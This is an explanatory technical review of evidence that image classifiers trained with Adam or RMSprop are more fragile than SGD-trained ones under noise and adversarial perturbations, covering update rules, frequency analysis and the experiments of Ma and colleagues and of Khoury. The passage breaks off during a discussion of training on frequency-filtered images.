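# Adaptive optimizers and reliance on low-variance input directions

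## What is claimed about adaptive optimizers, and what is needed to follow it?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss (a measure of error) into a change to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and multiplies it by a single number, the learning rate, which is the same for all weights. Adaptive methods such as Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad also divide each weight's step by a measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. A large network usually has enough weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well, and different optimizers reach different settings. An optimizer's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

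Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects how well a network handles slightly altered inputs. They trained classifiers on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSprop. The three optimizers gave similar accuracy on unmodified test images, but the SGD networks did better on images with added noise or small, deliberately chosen changes. On altered images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the SGD networks averaged about 56% accuracy, against 45% for Adam. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to components of the images, mostly fine detail, that a classifier does not need. Training only weakly constrains the weights that respond to these components, and adaptive methods tend to leave those weights larger than SGD does.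 A disturbance in an unneeded component then changes the output.

The accuracy gap was measured on trained networks. The explanation for it has less support, which comes from experiments with filtered images and filtered noise and from a calculation for a linear model with three inputs.

The comparison concerns ordinary training, without any special defense. This case matters in practice because, according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025), many machine learning systems go without defenses to avoid the extra computation.

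Adaptive methods also dominate the training of large language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) lists the optimizers used to train prominent language models. Every disclosed optimizer on the list was a variant of Adam, of AdamW (Adam with a separate shrinking of the weights at every step) or of Muon, a newer method that acts on whole weight matrices. Muon and its variants are now more common than AdamW among the top-scoring models, according to *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026). But Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, finds no replacement that beats AdamW in every setting, and Muon users still train many parameters outside the hidden layers with AdamW. SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) remains a strong baseline in image classification, where most of the robustness evidence comes from, according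 to *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026).

### The update rules

Let w be the vector of weights, gₜ the gradient of the loss on the batch at step t, and η the learning rate. SGD is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

so a weight with a small gradient takes a small step. Gradient descent (GD), the version used in most of the theory, is the same rule with the gradient of the full loss in place of a batch.

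RMSprop keeps a running average v of the squared gradient, separately for every weight, and divides the step by its square root:

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η gₜ / (√vₜ + δ)

All operations act on each weight separately. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Most papers write it as ε, which also denotes the size of a perturbation. Adagrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients rather than their running average, so its steps shrink as training goes on.

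Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also averages the gradient itself:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + δ)

Here v follows the same formula as in RMSprop. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps. The corrected values are m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The suggested defaults are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and δ = 10⁻⁸. With these values, m averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, and v averages its square over roughly the last thousand.

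With β₁, β₂ and δ all at zero, Adam has no memory left and reduces to sign gradient descent (signGD):

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η sign(gₜ)

Ma and colleagues use signGD in their theory because Adam's dependence on past gradients makes exact analysis hard. Their β values weight the new gradient, whereas the usual convention weights the old average, so signGD has β₁ = β₂ = 1 in their notation.

SignGD trains deep networks poorly on its own, but *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) reports an experiment that supports using it as a stand-in for Adam. A variant of Adam that kept only the sign of the averaged gradient for each weight, and used the same step size for all weights, performed much like the original. This suggests that the sign accounts for most of what Adam does.

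Suppose a model has two weights whose gradients stay constant at 1 and 0.001, and let η = 0.01. Each step, SGD moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.00001. In Adam, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 for both weights and each moves by 0.01 (the second falls short by one part in 100,000 because of δ). RMSprop lacks Adam's correction for the early steps, so its first steps are larger, but by the same factor for both weights.

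The equalization has limits. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ averages out towards zero while √v̂ does not, so Adam's steps become small. Kingma and Ba call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio for this reason. A weight whose gradient is always exactly zero never moves under any of these rules, apart from weight decay. The rescaling also works on each weight separately, so it depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to be stored. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which randomly rotating those coordinates made Adam worse and left SGD unaffected. This dependence matters because the input directions at issue are usually mixtures of many pixels.

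### Variance along an input direction

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space. An input direction is a unit vector u in that space, and the dot product u·x measures how much of that direction the image x contains. The variance of u·x across a dataset is uᵀSu, where S is the covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of pixels varies together.

The eigenvectors of S, also called principal components, are directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Each has an eigenvalue λ equal to the variance along it. The variance along any other direction u is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared overlaps between u and the eigenvectors, so no direction has more variance than the top eigenvector or less than the bottom one.

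Suppose two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are the sum of the two pixels, (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.99, and their difference, (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.01. The data hardly vary along the difference, but the variances of the individual pixels would not reveal this.

Variance controls how fast plain gradient descent learns. In a linear model with squared error and centered inputs, the gradient along an eigenvector of the input covariance is its eigenvalue λ (the variance in that direction) times the remaining error in the weight. Each step with learning rate η therefore multiplies that error by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.5, the error along the sum nearly vanishes in one step, while the error along the difference takes about 140 steps to halve. Low input variance thus goes with small gradients, which adaptive methods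 scale up.

### Frequencies and the energy of images

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is a change of basis that replaces pixel values by the strengths of cosine waves. For a row of d pixels x₀, …, x_{d−1}, the strength of wave number k is

x̃ₖ = √(αₖ/d) · Σⱼ xⱼ cos[π(j + ½)k/d]

with α₀ = 1 and αₖ = 2 for all other k. At k = 0 the wave is flat and its strength is proportional to the average brightness; larger k means faster alternation between light and dark. For d = 2 the formula gives exactly the sum and difference of the example above. An image needs the transform twice, once along the rows and once along the columns.

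The cosine waves are unit vectors at right angles to one another, so the DCT is a rotation of input space, possibly with a reflection. It loses no information, and it preserves energy, the signal-processing term for the sum of squares, so the coefficients have the same energy as the pixels. A linear model gives the same output in either basis if its weights are transformed in the same way. Each frequency component is therefore a direction in input space with its own variance.

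A cosine wave is also close to a principal component of photographs. Cosine waves are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix if an image's statistics are the same at every position and the image continues as a mirror reflection past its edges. Photographs meet these conditions only approximately, but Ma and colleagues assume them in their linear model by making the covariance exactly diagonal in the DCT basis. Ding and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the gradients of convolution kernels, where the DCT is the only orthonormal basis that diagonalizes the covariance for all such statistics.

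Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies because they consist largely of surfaces over which brightness changes slowly. Neighboring pixels are nearly equal except at edges and in fine texture, so waves that alternate from pixel to pixel contribute little to the image. Across many photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, so a component at frequency 16 has about 1/256 as much power as one at frequency 1. (Ma and colleagues apply this law to the magnitude, but it describes the power, which is the square of the magnitude.)

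In two dimensions, high-frequency components also far outnumber low-frequency ones. The range from frequency 1 to 16 spans four doublings. Under the 1/f² law, each doubling holds about a quarter of the energy in that range, but the last one (8 to 16) contains about three quarters of the components. Most frequency directions in an image therefore have low variance. Image compression has long exploited this by storing high frequencies coarsely or dropping them.

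### Perturbations and risk

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after the inputs are perturbed, where the type and size of the perturbation are stated. Three types of perturbation recur in the experiments.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Because the DCT is a rotation, the noise has the same expected energy, σ², in every frequency component. A photograph's energy is concentrated at low frequencies, so noise that is small compared with the low-frequency content can exceed the natural variation at high frequencies.

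An attack is an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change within a limit. In an ℓ2-bounded attack, the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, may not exceed ε. In an ℓ∞-bounded attack, every pixel value may change at once, but none by more than ε. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, a common choice, can produce a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. An attack may miss the most damaging change, so the accuracy measured under the attack is an upper limit on the accuracy under that change.

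For a linear model with output w·x, the effect of each perturbation has a simple form:

| Perturbation | Size of the change in output |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ |
| Worst ℓ2 change | ε‖w‖₂, reached by moving the input along w |
| Worst ℓ∞ change | ε‖w‖₁, reached by moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign |

Here ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. Noise on d pixel values has a typical length of σ√d. An ℓ2 attack of the same length changes the output √d times as much as the noise typically does, which is a factor of 55 for the small color image. Resistance to noise and resistance to attack are therefore related, but a model that looks safe under one may fail badly under the other.

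Adversarial risk puts the worst case into the loss. Standard risk is the expected loss E[ℓ(X, Y; w)] on a fresh input X with label Y. Adversarial risk is

E[ max over ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(X + Δ, Y; w) ]

with the maximum inside the expectation, so each input gets its own worst perturbation Δ. At ε = 0 the two risks coincide.

### Directions without variance, without information, or with both in small amounts

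"Low variance" covers cases that have quite different consequences for a trained model.

The training data do not vary along a zero-variance direction. Suppose two pixels are always equal and the correct output is their sum. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) then make identical predictions on every training and test image, so the loss does not favor any of them. If the first pixel rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, the correct output stays the same, but the outputs of the three models change by 0, 0.02 and 2. Only the starting weights, the optimizer and any penalty on the size of the weights determine which of these solutions training reaches.

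In a low-variance, uninformative direction, the data vary slightly, and the variation is unrelated to the label. With unlimited data, the best weight is zero, though the loss has only a weak gradient towards it. With limited data, chance correlations with the label produce a spurious weight, which is larger when the variance is smaller. In the two-pixel example with correlation 0.99, a least-squares fit to 1,000 examples whose labels carry noise of variance 1 typically puts a spurious weight of about 0.32 on the difference of the pixels and 0.02 on their sum.

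A low-variance direction is informative if the label depends on it. Suppose the label includes ten times the difference component, whose variance is 0.01. That term contributes a variance of 1 to the label, so a model that ignores it makes errors even on clean data. A model that learns it needs a weight of 10, which amplifies any disturbance along that direction tenfold. The correct solution has this sensitivity regardless of which optimizer finds it.

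The theory of Ma and colleagues covers a slightly different case from their experiments. Their linear model assigns the irrelevant frequencies a variance of exactly zero, whereas the high frequencies in photographs vary a little. The experiments call a frequency irrelevant if removing it from the training images barely lowers accuracy on the original test set. This shows that the remaining frequencies suffice, but the removed one may still carry information about the label that lower frequencies duplicate. A network trained on the full images could then lower its loss by using the removed frequency, so a large weight on it would not necessarily be a side effect of the optimizer.

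## Are image classifiers trained with Adam or RMSprop more fragile at equal clean accuracy?

The two most direct tests disagree. Ma and colleagues found that SGD networks kept more of their accuracy than Adam and RMSprop networks when images were perturbed. This held on all seven of their datasets, with a few exceptions under the weakest perturbations. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, tested five optimizers on two datasets and found no consistent order of robustness among networks trained in the ordinary way. Ma and colleagues chose learning rates for accuracy on clean images, while Khoury chose them for robustness.

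### How Ma and colleagues trained and tested their networks

The seven datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), Caltech101 (objects in 101 categories) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Ma and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For the other five, they used PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that skip groups of layers.

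They trained three networks for each combination of dataset and optimizer, each from different random starting weights. Training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and the learning rate was cut tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. For each optimizer, they tried a wide range of initial learning rates and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images. The selected rates were between 0.05 and 0.3 for SGD and between 0.0002 and 0.001 for the adaptive methods.

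The set-up left out several common parts of training. SGD and RMSprop ran without momentum, and no optimizer used weight decay, which Ma says was meant to remove other influences on robustness. The networks had no batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's activations over each batch, because earlier work had found that it affects robustness. The only data augmentation was random horizontal flipping, on five of the datasets, since a flip does not change how an image's energy is spread over frequencies. These choices make it easier to attribute a difference to the optimizer, but they also mean that the main results describe networks few practitioners would train.

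Ma and colleagues then tested each network against Gaussian noise, ℓ2-bounded attacks and ℓ∞-bounded attacks, at three sizes each. They generated the attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack algorithms, one of which works without gradients. They chose the sizes for each dataset so that the differences between optimizers fell in a similar range on every dataset, so the sizes of these differences cannot be compared across datasets.

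### Accuracy under noise and attack

The table gives a selection of the results, as percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three networks.

| Dataset and test | SGD | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.16 | 90.73 | 90.46 |
| CIFAR-10, noise, σ² = 0.007 | 68.66 | 58.54 | 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.2 | 37.57 | 29.60 | 25.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack, ε = 2/255 | 21.27 | 13.93 | 14.03 |
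| Imagenette, clean | 89.44 | 89.75 | 89.77 |
| Imagenette, noise, σ² = 0.05 | 67.23 | 29.05 | 28.28 |
| Imagenette, ℓ2 attack, ε = 1.0 | 44.13 | 31.53 | 30.27 |
| Caltech101, clean | 70.80 | 72.32 | 73.82 |
| Caltech101, noise, σ² = 0.05 | 57.67 | 19.88 | 51.34 |
| Caltech101, ℓ2 attack, ε = 1.0 | 47.03 | 44.47 | 11.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points, but under the strongest noise the SGD networks are 10 points more accurate than the Adam networks. On Imagenette, the clean accuracies are even closer, but the gap under medium noise is 38 points. That noise is heavy, with a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

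The attacks are far smaller than the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with variance 0.007 has a typical length of about 4.6, 23 times the limit for the ℓ2 attack in the table. The attack still does more damage, as expected of a worst-case change.

None of the networks withstands attacks of the size usually used to test defenses. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, half the common benchmark value, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 0.93% for SGD, 0.20% for Adam and 0.33% for RMSprop. The SGD networks are more robust only in that they fail at somewhat larger perturbations than the others.

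The CIFAR-100 averages of about 56% for SGD and 45% for Adam are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. If only the highest-scoring class counts, average accuracy under the same three perturbations is 16% for SGD and 9% for Adam, so SGD still leads. Ma and colleagues used top-5 accuracy for CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 in their summary because it brought those datasets into the same range as the ones with ten classes.

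### Exceptions and uncertainty

Ma and colleagues describe the SGD models as the most robust to all three kinds of perturbation on every dataset. Their full results contain 63 combinations of dataset, perturbation type and size. Counting only the highest-scoring class, SGD has the best accuracy in 59 of them. The other four all occur at the smallest size of the perturbation:

| Exception | SGD | Best adaptive method |
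|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise, σ² = 0.01 | 98.59 | Adam, 98.86 |
| SVHN, noise, σ² = 0.001 | 95.68 | Adam, 96.03 |
| Caltech101, noise, σ² = 0.01 | 68.13 | RMSprop, 69.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.1 | 28.47 | RMSprop, 28.90 |

In each of these cases the adaptive network also had higher clean accuracy, and the perturbation narrowed its lead. On Caltech101, for instance, RMSprop led by 3.0 points on clean images and by 1.25 under weak noise. The SGD networks lost the least accuracy relative to clean images in all 63 combinations. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the claim that adaptively trained networks lose more accuracy, but they show that an SGD network is not always the better choice when perturbations are mild.

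SGD had the lowest clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, usually by less than a point. Other research has found that robustness and clean accuracy can trade off, so this small difference might explain some of the robustness gap, but it is unlikely to explain much. On Imagenette, clean accuracy differed by only 0.3 points while the robustness gap was 38 points, and on FashionMNIST the SGD networks were the best on clean images and under every perturbation.

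The published averages over three runs come without a measure of spread, and the number of attacked images seems to have been small. Nearly all the accuracies under attack are, up to rounding, multiples of one thirtieth of a percentage point, as they would be if each run used 1,000 images. On MNIST, the ℓ2 results are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests only 100 images per run. In a single run, the standard error is about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 50% with 1,000 images, and about 3.4 points for an accuracy near 87% with 100 images.

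The 0.43-point exception on CIFAR-100 is thus too small to be meaningful, as is the difference between SGD (87.33%) and Adam (86.00%) under the medium ℓ2 attack on MNIST. The larger gaps, such as the 8 points between SGD and Adam under the medium ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, are well outside this error. The noise results do not have this problem, since their finer steps indicate much larger test sets.

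### Adam and RMSprop do not fail alike

On Caltech101, Adam is more fragile than RMSprop under medium noise but less fragile under the medium ℓ2 attack. With noise, accuracy falls to 20% for Adam and 51% for RMSprop. Under the attack, it falls to 44% for Adam, which is close to SGD, and 11% for RMSprop.

The reversal on Caltech101 would be hard to produce in a linear model. There, ‖w‖₂ sets the response to both perturbations, so if two models have similar clean outputs, the one more sensitive to noise is also more sensitive to attack. A single number for overall sensitivity therefore can't describe these networks. One possible cause of the reversal is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for RMSprop on this dataset and 0.0002 for Adam. Another is that the two optimizers produce different kinds of solution even though both rescale their steps. The study can't separate these explanations because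 it reports robustness only at the learning rate that gave each optimizer its best clean accuracy.

### Batch normalization and momentum

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with batch normalization on the five datasets that use PreActResNet18. SGD still did better in 40 of 45 combinations, but the gaps changed. The next table gives SGD's lead over Adam in percentage points under the strongest noise and the medium ℓ2 attack.

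| Dataset | Noise, without | Noise, with | ℓ2 attack, without | ℓ2 attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| Caltech101 | 34.9 | 15.5 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Imagenette | 32.5 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |

Batch normalization shrank SGD's lead under strong noise on every dataset and almost removed it on CIFAR-100, but the lead under attack grew on four of the five datasets. RMSprop no longer collapsed on Caltech101, where it kept 44.6% under the medium ℓ2 attack, slightly more than SGD. Since most convolutional networks in use have some form of normalization, these figures are probably a better guide to practice than the main results, and they show a much smaller gap under noise.

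On the two CIFAR datasets, batch normalization affected accuracy under the strongest noise more than the optimizer did. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of the SGD networks from 69% to 43%, below the 59% that the Adam networks reached without it. On the other three datasets, the choice between SGD and Adam made the larger difference.

Some entries in the batch-normalization results look like clerical errors, but they don't affect the comparison in the table above. SGD's accuracy on SVHN is higher with noise added (95.81%) than on clean images (94.16%). On Imagenette, the accuracies of all three optimizers under the medium ℓ∞ attack are identical to those without batch normalization. Ma repeated these figures unchanged in 2025.

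Momentum could also have confounded the main comparison, because Adam averages past gradients and plain SGD does not. This is unlikely, since RMSprop ran without momentum and was fragile too. Ma and colleagues checked for this effect by adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD on the same five datasets, with everything else unchanged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 66.8% under the strongest noise and rose from 37.6% to 38.1% under the medium ℓ2 attack. On Imagenette, momentum improved resistance to most of the attacks.

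Compared with the Adam and RMSprop networks from the main experiment, SGD with momentum was the most robust in 38 of 45 combinations, while plain SGD was in 42. On Caltech101, Adam was more robust than SGD with momentum under the weak and medium ℓ2 attacks and the weakest ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-100, SGD with momentum had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, five points below Adam's, so that comparison was not at equal clean accuracy.

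This experiment also varied the effective step size, because it added momentum of 0.9 without changing the learning rate. When the gradient is steady, that momentum makes each step up to ten times longer. SGD's robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN hardly changed, so it does not seem to depend on a precisely chosen learning rate on these datasets. The study includes no corresponding test for Adam or RMSprop.

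### Audio and a vision transformer

Ma and colleagues also compared the optimizers in two settings other than convolutional networks for images. In the first, they trained classifiers on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words. Clean accuracy was 85.1% for SGD, 85.5% for Adam and 84.7% for RMSprop. SGD was the most accurate under all nine perturbations, but its lead varied widely. It beat Adam by 1 point under medium noise (39.9% against 38.9%) and by 9 points under the weakest ℓ2 attack (70.0% against 60.7%).

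All three optimizers started from a learning rate of 0.1 in this test. That is normal for SGD but a hundred times Adam's suggested default and at least two hundred times the rates used with Adam on the images. Adam still reached the same clean accuracy as SGD, so the rate did not prevent learning. But it may have affected robustness, so the audio result is weaker evidence than the image results.

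The other check used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. Ma and colleagues took one that others had trained on ImageNet with Adam and retrained only its head, the part that turns features into class scores, for ten epochs on Imagenette with each optimizer. Under the strongest noise, the SGD version scored 91.3%, Adam 88.6% and RMSprop 89.9%. Under the weakest noise, SGD scored 99.1% and the other two 99.5%. The smallest ℓ2 attack reduced all three to between 5% and 6.2%, and the larger ones reduced them to zero.

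This provides little evidence about transformers trained with SGD, because all three versions shared the same features, which were learned with Adam. The differences between the versions come only from the head, and the attack results are too close to zero to support a ranking.

### Khoury's networks, tuned for robustness

Khoury compared SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, Adagrad and RMSprop on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers with pooling and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet18. All optimizers started from the same weights and ran for 100 epochs. Khoury trained one network for each learning rate (and, where it applied, momentum value) on a grid and picked the settings that gave the most robust network on 5,000 validation images. Khoury then trained a new network with those settings for the final test.

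Khoury mainly attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. Khoury ran PGD from several random starting points and with several step sizes, and also used an attack that needs no gradients. An image counted as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeded.

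Instead of accuracy at a chosen ε, Khoury reports an average over all sizes up to a maximum, the normalized area under the robustness curve:

(1/ε_max) ∫₀^{ε_max} acc(ε) dε

Here acc(ε) is the accuracy under attacks of size ε. A network that kept 90% accuracy over the whole range would score 0.90. One whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 90% to zero over the first tenth of the range would score 0.045. The results for ordinary training were:

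| Optimizer | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Adam | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| RMSprop | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Adagrad | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Only the ℓ2 results on MNIST separate the two families of optimizers as Ma and colleagues would predict. Against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, RMSprop did clearly best and plain SGD tied for last. At ε = 0.2, the RMSprop network classified 22% of the images correctly, compared with 7% for Adam, the next best. Khoury considered this the only notable qualitative difference in the experiments.

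On CIFAR-10, the five optimizers have no consistent robustness ranking. SGD with momentum is the most robust against ℓ∞ attacks but the least robust against ℓ2 attacks. Plain SGD is the least robust against ℓ∞ attacks and ties with Adam and RMSprop against ℓ2 attacks. Adding momentum to SGD made as much difference as switching between non-adaptive and adaptive optimizers. Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently give more robust models, but this conclusion also draws on adversarially trained networks, and the results from networks trained without adversarial examples don't support it on their own.

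### What could explain the disagreement

The most plausible explanation for the different results is the rule used to choose the learning rate. Several learning rates may give nearly the same clean accuracy but different robustness. If so, choosing by clean accuracy leaves robustness more or less to chance, and one optimizer may consistently end up less robust than another. Choosing by robustness removes that disadvantage if some learning rate avoids it. Both results could then be right. Adam and RMSprop would produce more fragile networks when people tune for accuracy, as most do, and comparable networks when they tune for robustness.

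The ℓ∞ results on MNIST fit this reading. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the RMSprop network kept 7% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and the SGD network kept 32%. Khoury's RMSprop network kept 22% at ε = 0.2, three times the accuracy under twice the perturbation. The two RMSprop networks thus differed about as much as the RMSprop and SGD networks did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. But the two studies used different networks and attacks, so the difference between their RMSprop results cannot all be attributed to the learning rate.

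Khoury's rule does not hold clean accuracy equal, since it can select a setting that is more robust at moderate ε but slightly less accurate on clean images. The grids also differed in size. On MNIST, SGD with momentum had 24 settings, plain SGD had eight, and each adaptive method had five. A larger grid gives more chances of finding a robust network, so this should have favored momentum SGD, but it led in only one of the four tests.

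Chance is another possible explanation. Khoury's final test of ordinary training used 20 networks, one for each combination of five optimizers, two datasets and two attack types. A difference of 0.02 between single networks could easily reverse with other starting weights. SGD's lead of 0.06 over Adam against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST is more credible, especially as momentum SGD has nearly the same lead.

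Near-zero accuracies make the CIFAR-10 results hard to interpret. If accuracy falls linearly from 90% to zero, an area of 0.02 means accuracy reaches zero after about 4% of the range, and an area of 0.06 means about 13%. The rest of the range then gives no information about which optimizer is more robust. Ma and colleagues used attacks small enough to leave measurable accuracy, and found SGD ahead of Adam by 3 points at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 and by 7 points at 2/255. An average over a long range could miss such a difference. This explanation does not apply to MNIST, where Khoury's areas are large.

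Attack strength may also have affected the results. An attack that follows gradients can fail on a network whose gradients carry little information, making the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack adjusts its own step sizes and combines four methods, so it is less likely than plain PGD to fail in this way. Khoury's use of several step sizes, random restarts and a gradient-free attack reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The surprising result for RMSprop on MNIST would be the first to check with a stronger attack.

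Weight decay is less likely to explain why the two studies differ. Ma and colleagues turned it off, and Khoury's search covered only learning rate and momentum. It matters more for how well either result generalizes to ordinary practice. Weight decay shrinks weights that the training loss does not constrain, and under the proposed explanation, those weights cause the fragility. In slides for their 2024 conference talk, Ma and colleagues suggest an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, or AdamW, as a possible remedy, but show no test of it. Their main comparison may therefore overstate the gap between SGD and a well-regularized adaptive method.

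The comparison by Ma and colleagues also has a confound that would remain even if the two studies agreed. They trained every network for the same number of epochs, not to the same training loss. Training loss can keep falling after accuracy stops rising, so two networks can have equal test accuracy even though one fits the training images much more closely. If Adam reached a lower training loss in 200 epochs, some of its fragility might come from longer effective training. A comparison at matched training loss would separate this effect from that of the direction in which the optimizer moves the weights.

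### Comparisons on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, many times more images than any dataset in the two studies. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which came out before Ma and colleagues' work, used it to compare many architectures and training techniques, including SGD and AdamW. Compared with SGD, AdamW mostly lowered robustness for ResNet and RegNetX, two families of ordinary convolutional networks, but raised it for MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, which are designed for devices with little computing power.

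For the largest MobileNetV3, switching from SGD to AdamW raised the robustness score against PGD (100% minus the attack's success rate) from 11.4 to 21.6. Clean accuracy also rose, from 69.2% to 73.6%, so the two networks aren't matched on clean accuracy, and SGD may simply have trained this architecture badly. Still, the result shows that an adaptive method can produce the more robust network when it also produces the more accurate one. AdamW's weight decay is another difference from the comparison by Ma and colleagues. The ResNet result is more relevant to their claim and agrees with it.

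*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD, Adam and Muon on a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with each optimizer tuned by the same protocol. Muon gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. The study's margins, the amounts by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score, indirectly suggest that Adam ranks above SGD. At the final layer, the margins were 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

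Adam's larger margins here do not necessarily mean that it is more robust than SGD. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles every margin without changing any decision, and a large margin offers little protection if small changes in the input change the scores a lot. The margins are a reason to doubt that SGD's advantage extends to every setting, but they do not measure accuracy under noise or attack.

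The question is different under adversarial training, which optimizes robustness directly. There too, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon improves robustness more than AdamW does, and that it performs competitively with SGD in several settings.

### Where equal clean accuracy is available

The comparison makes sense only for tasks on which both adaptive optimizers and SGD train well. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) reports mixed evidence from tuned optimizers. Adam and its relatives are often strong in machine translation, speech recognition, generative modeling and recommender systems, while SGD and its relatives can do better in classical convolutional image classification, graph prediction and MRI reconstruction. Ma and colleagues worked mostly on image classification with convolutional networks, which is therefore among the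 tasks most favorable to SGD.

The comparison is hardly possible for language models. Ruan and colleagues compared only Muon and Adam in their language experiments, leaving out SGD because it does not train GPT-style models effectively. A poorly trained SGD model could lose less accuracy under perturbation just because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with.

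## Is high-frequency image content what makes these models fragile?

Ma and colleagues found in their experiments that high-frequency noise hurts adaptively trained networks more than networks trained with SGD. They also argue that these frequencies are irrelevant to the task, so any weight on them is a by-product of training. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because a network can often stay accurate without a frequency that still predicts the label.

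### Training on filtered images

To find out which frequencies a classifier needs, Ma and colleagues removed some of them from the training images and left the test images unchanged. They computed the DCT of each training image, set a share p of its coefficients to zero, and converted the result back into pixels:

x_filtered = Cᵀ(M ⊙ (C x Cᵀ))C

Here x is the image as a square array of pixel values, C is the DCT matrix, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. They trained networks on the filtered images, with p between 10% and 90%, and measured accuracy on the original test set.

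One version of the filter removed the highest frequencies, the same set for every image. The other removed the coefficients with the smallest magnitudes, which differ from image to image. Accuracy stayed high with both versions, even after they removed more than half of the coefficients.

The magnitude filter reveals less about input directions than the frequency filter, which removes the same directions from every image. The magnitude filter may drop a coefficient from one image and keep it in another, so a frequency need not disappear from the whole training set. It also changes each image as little as possible for a given number of dropped coefficients.

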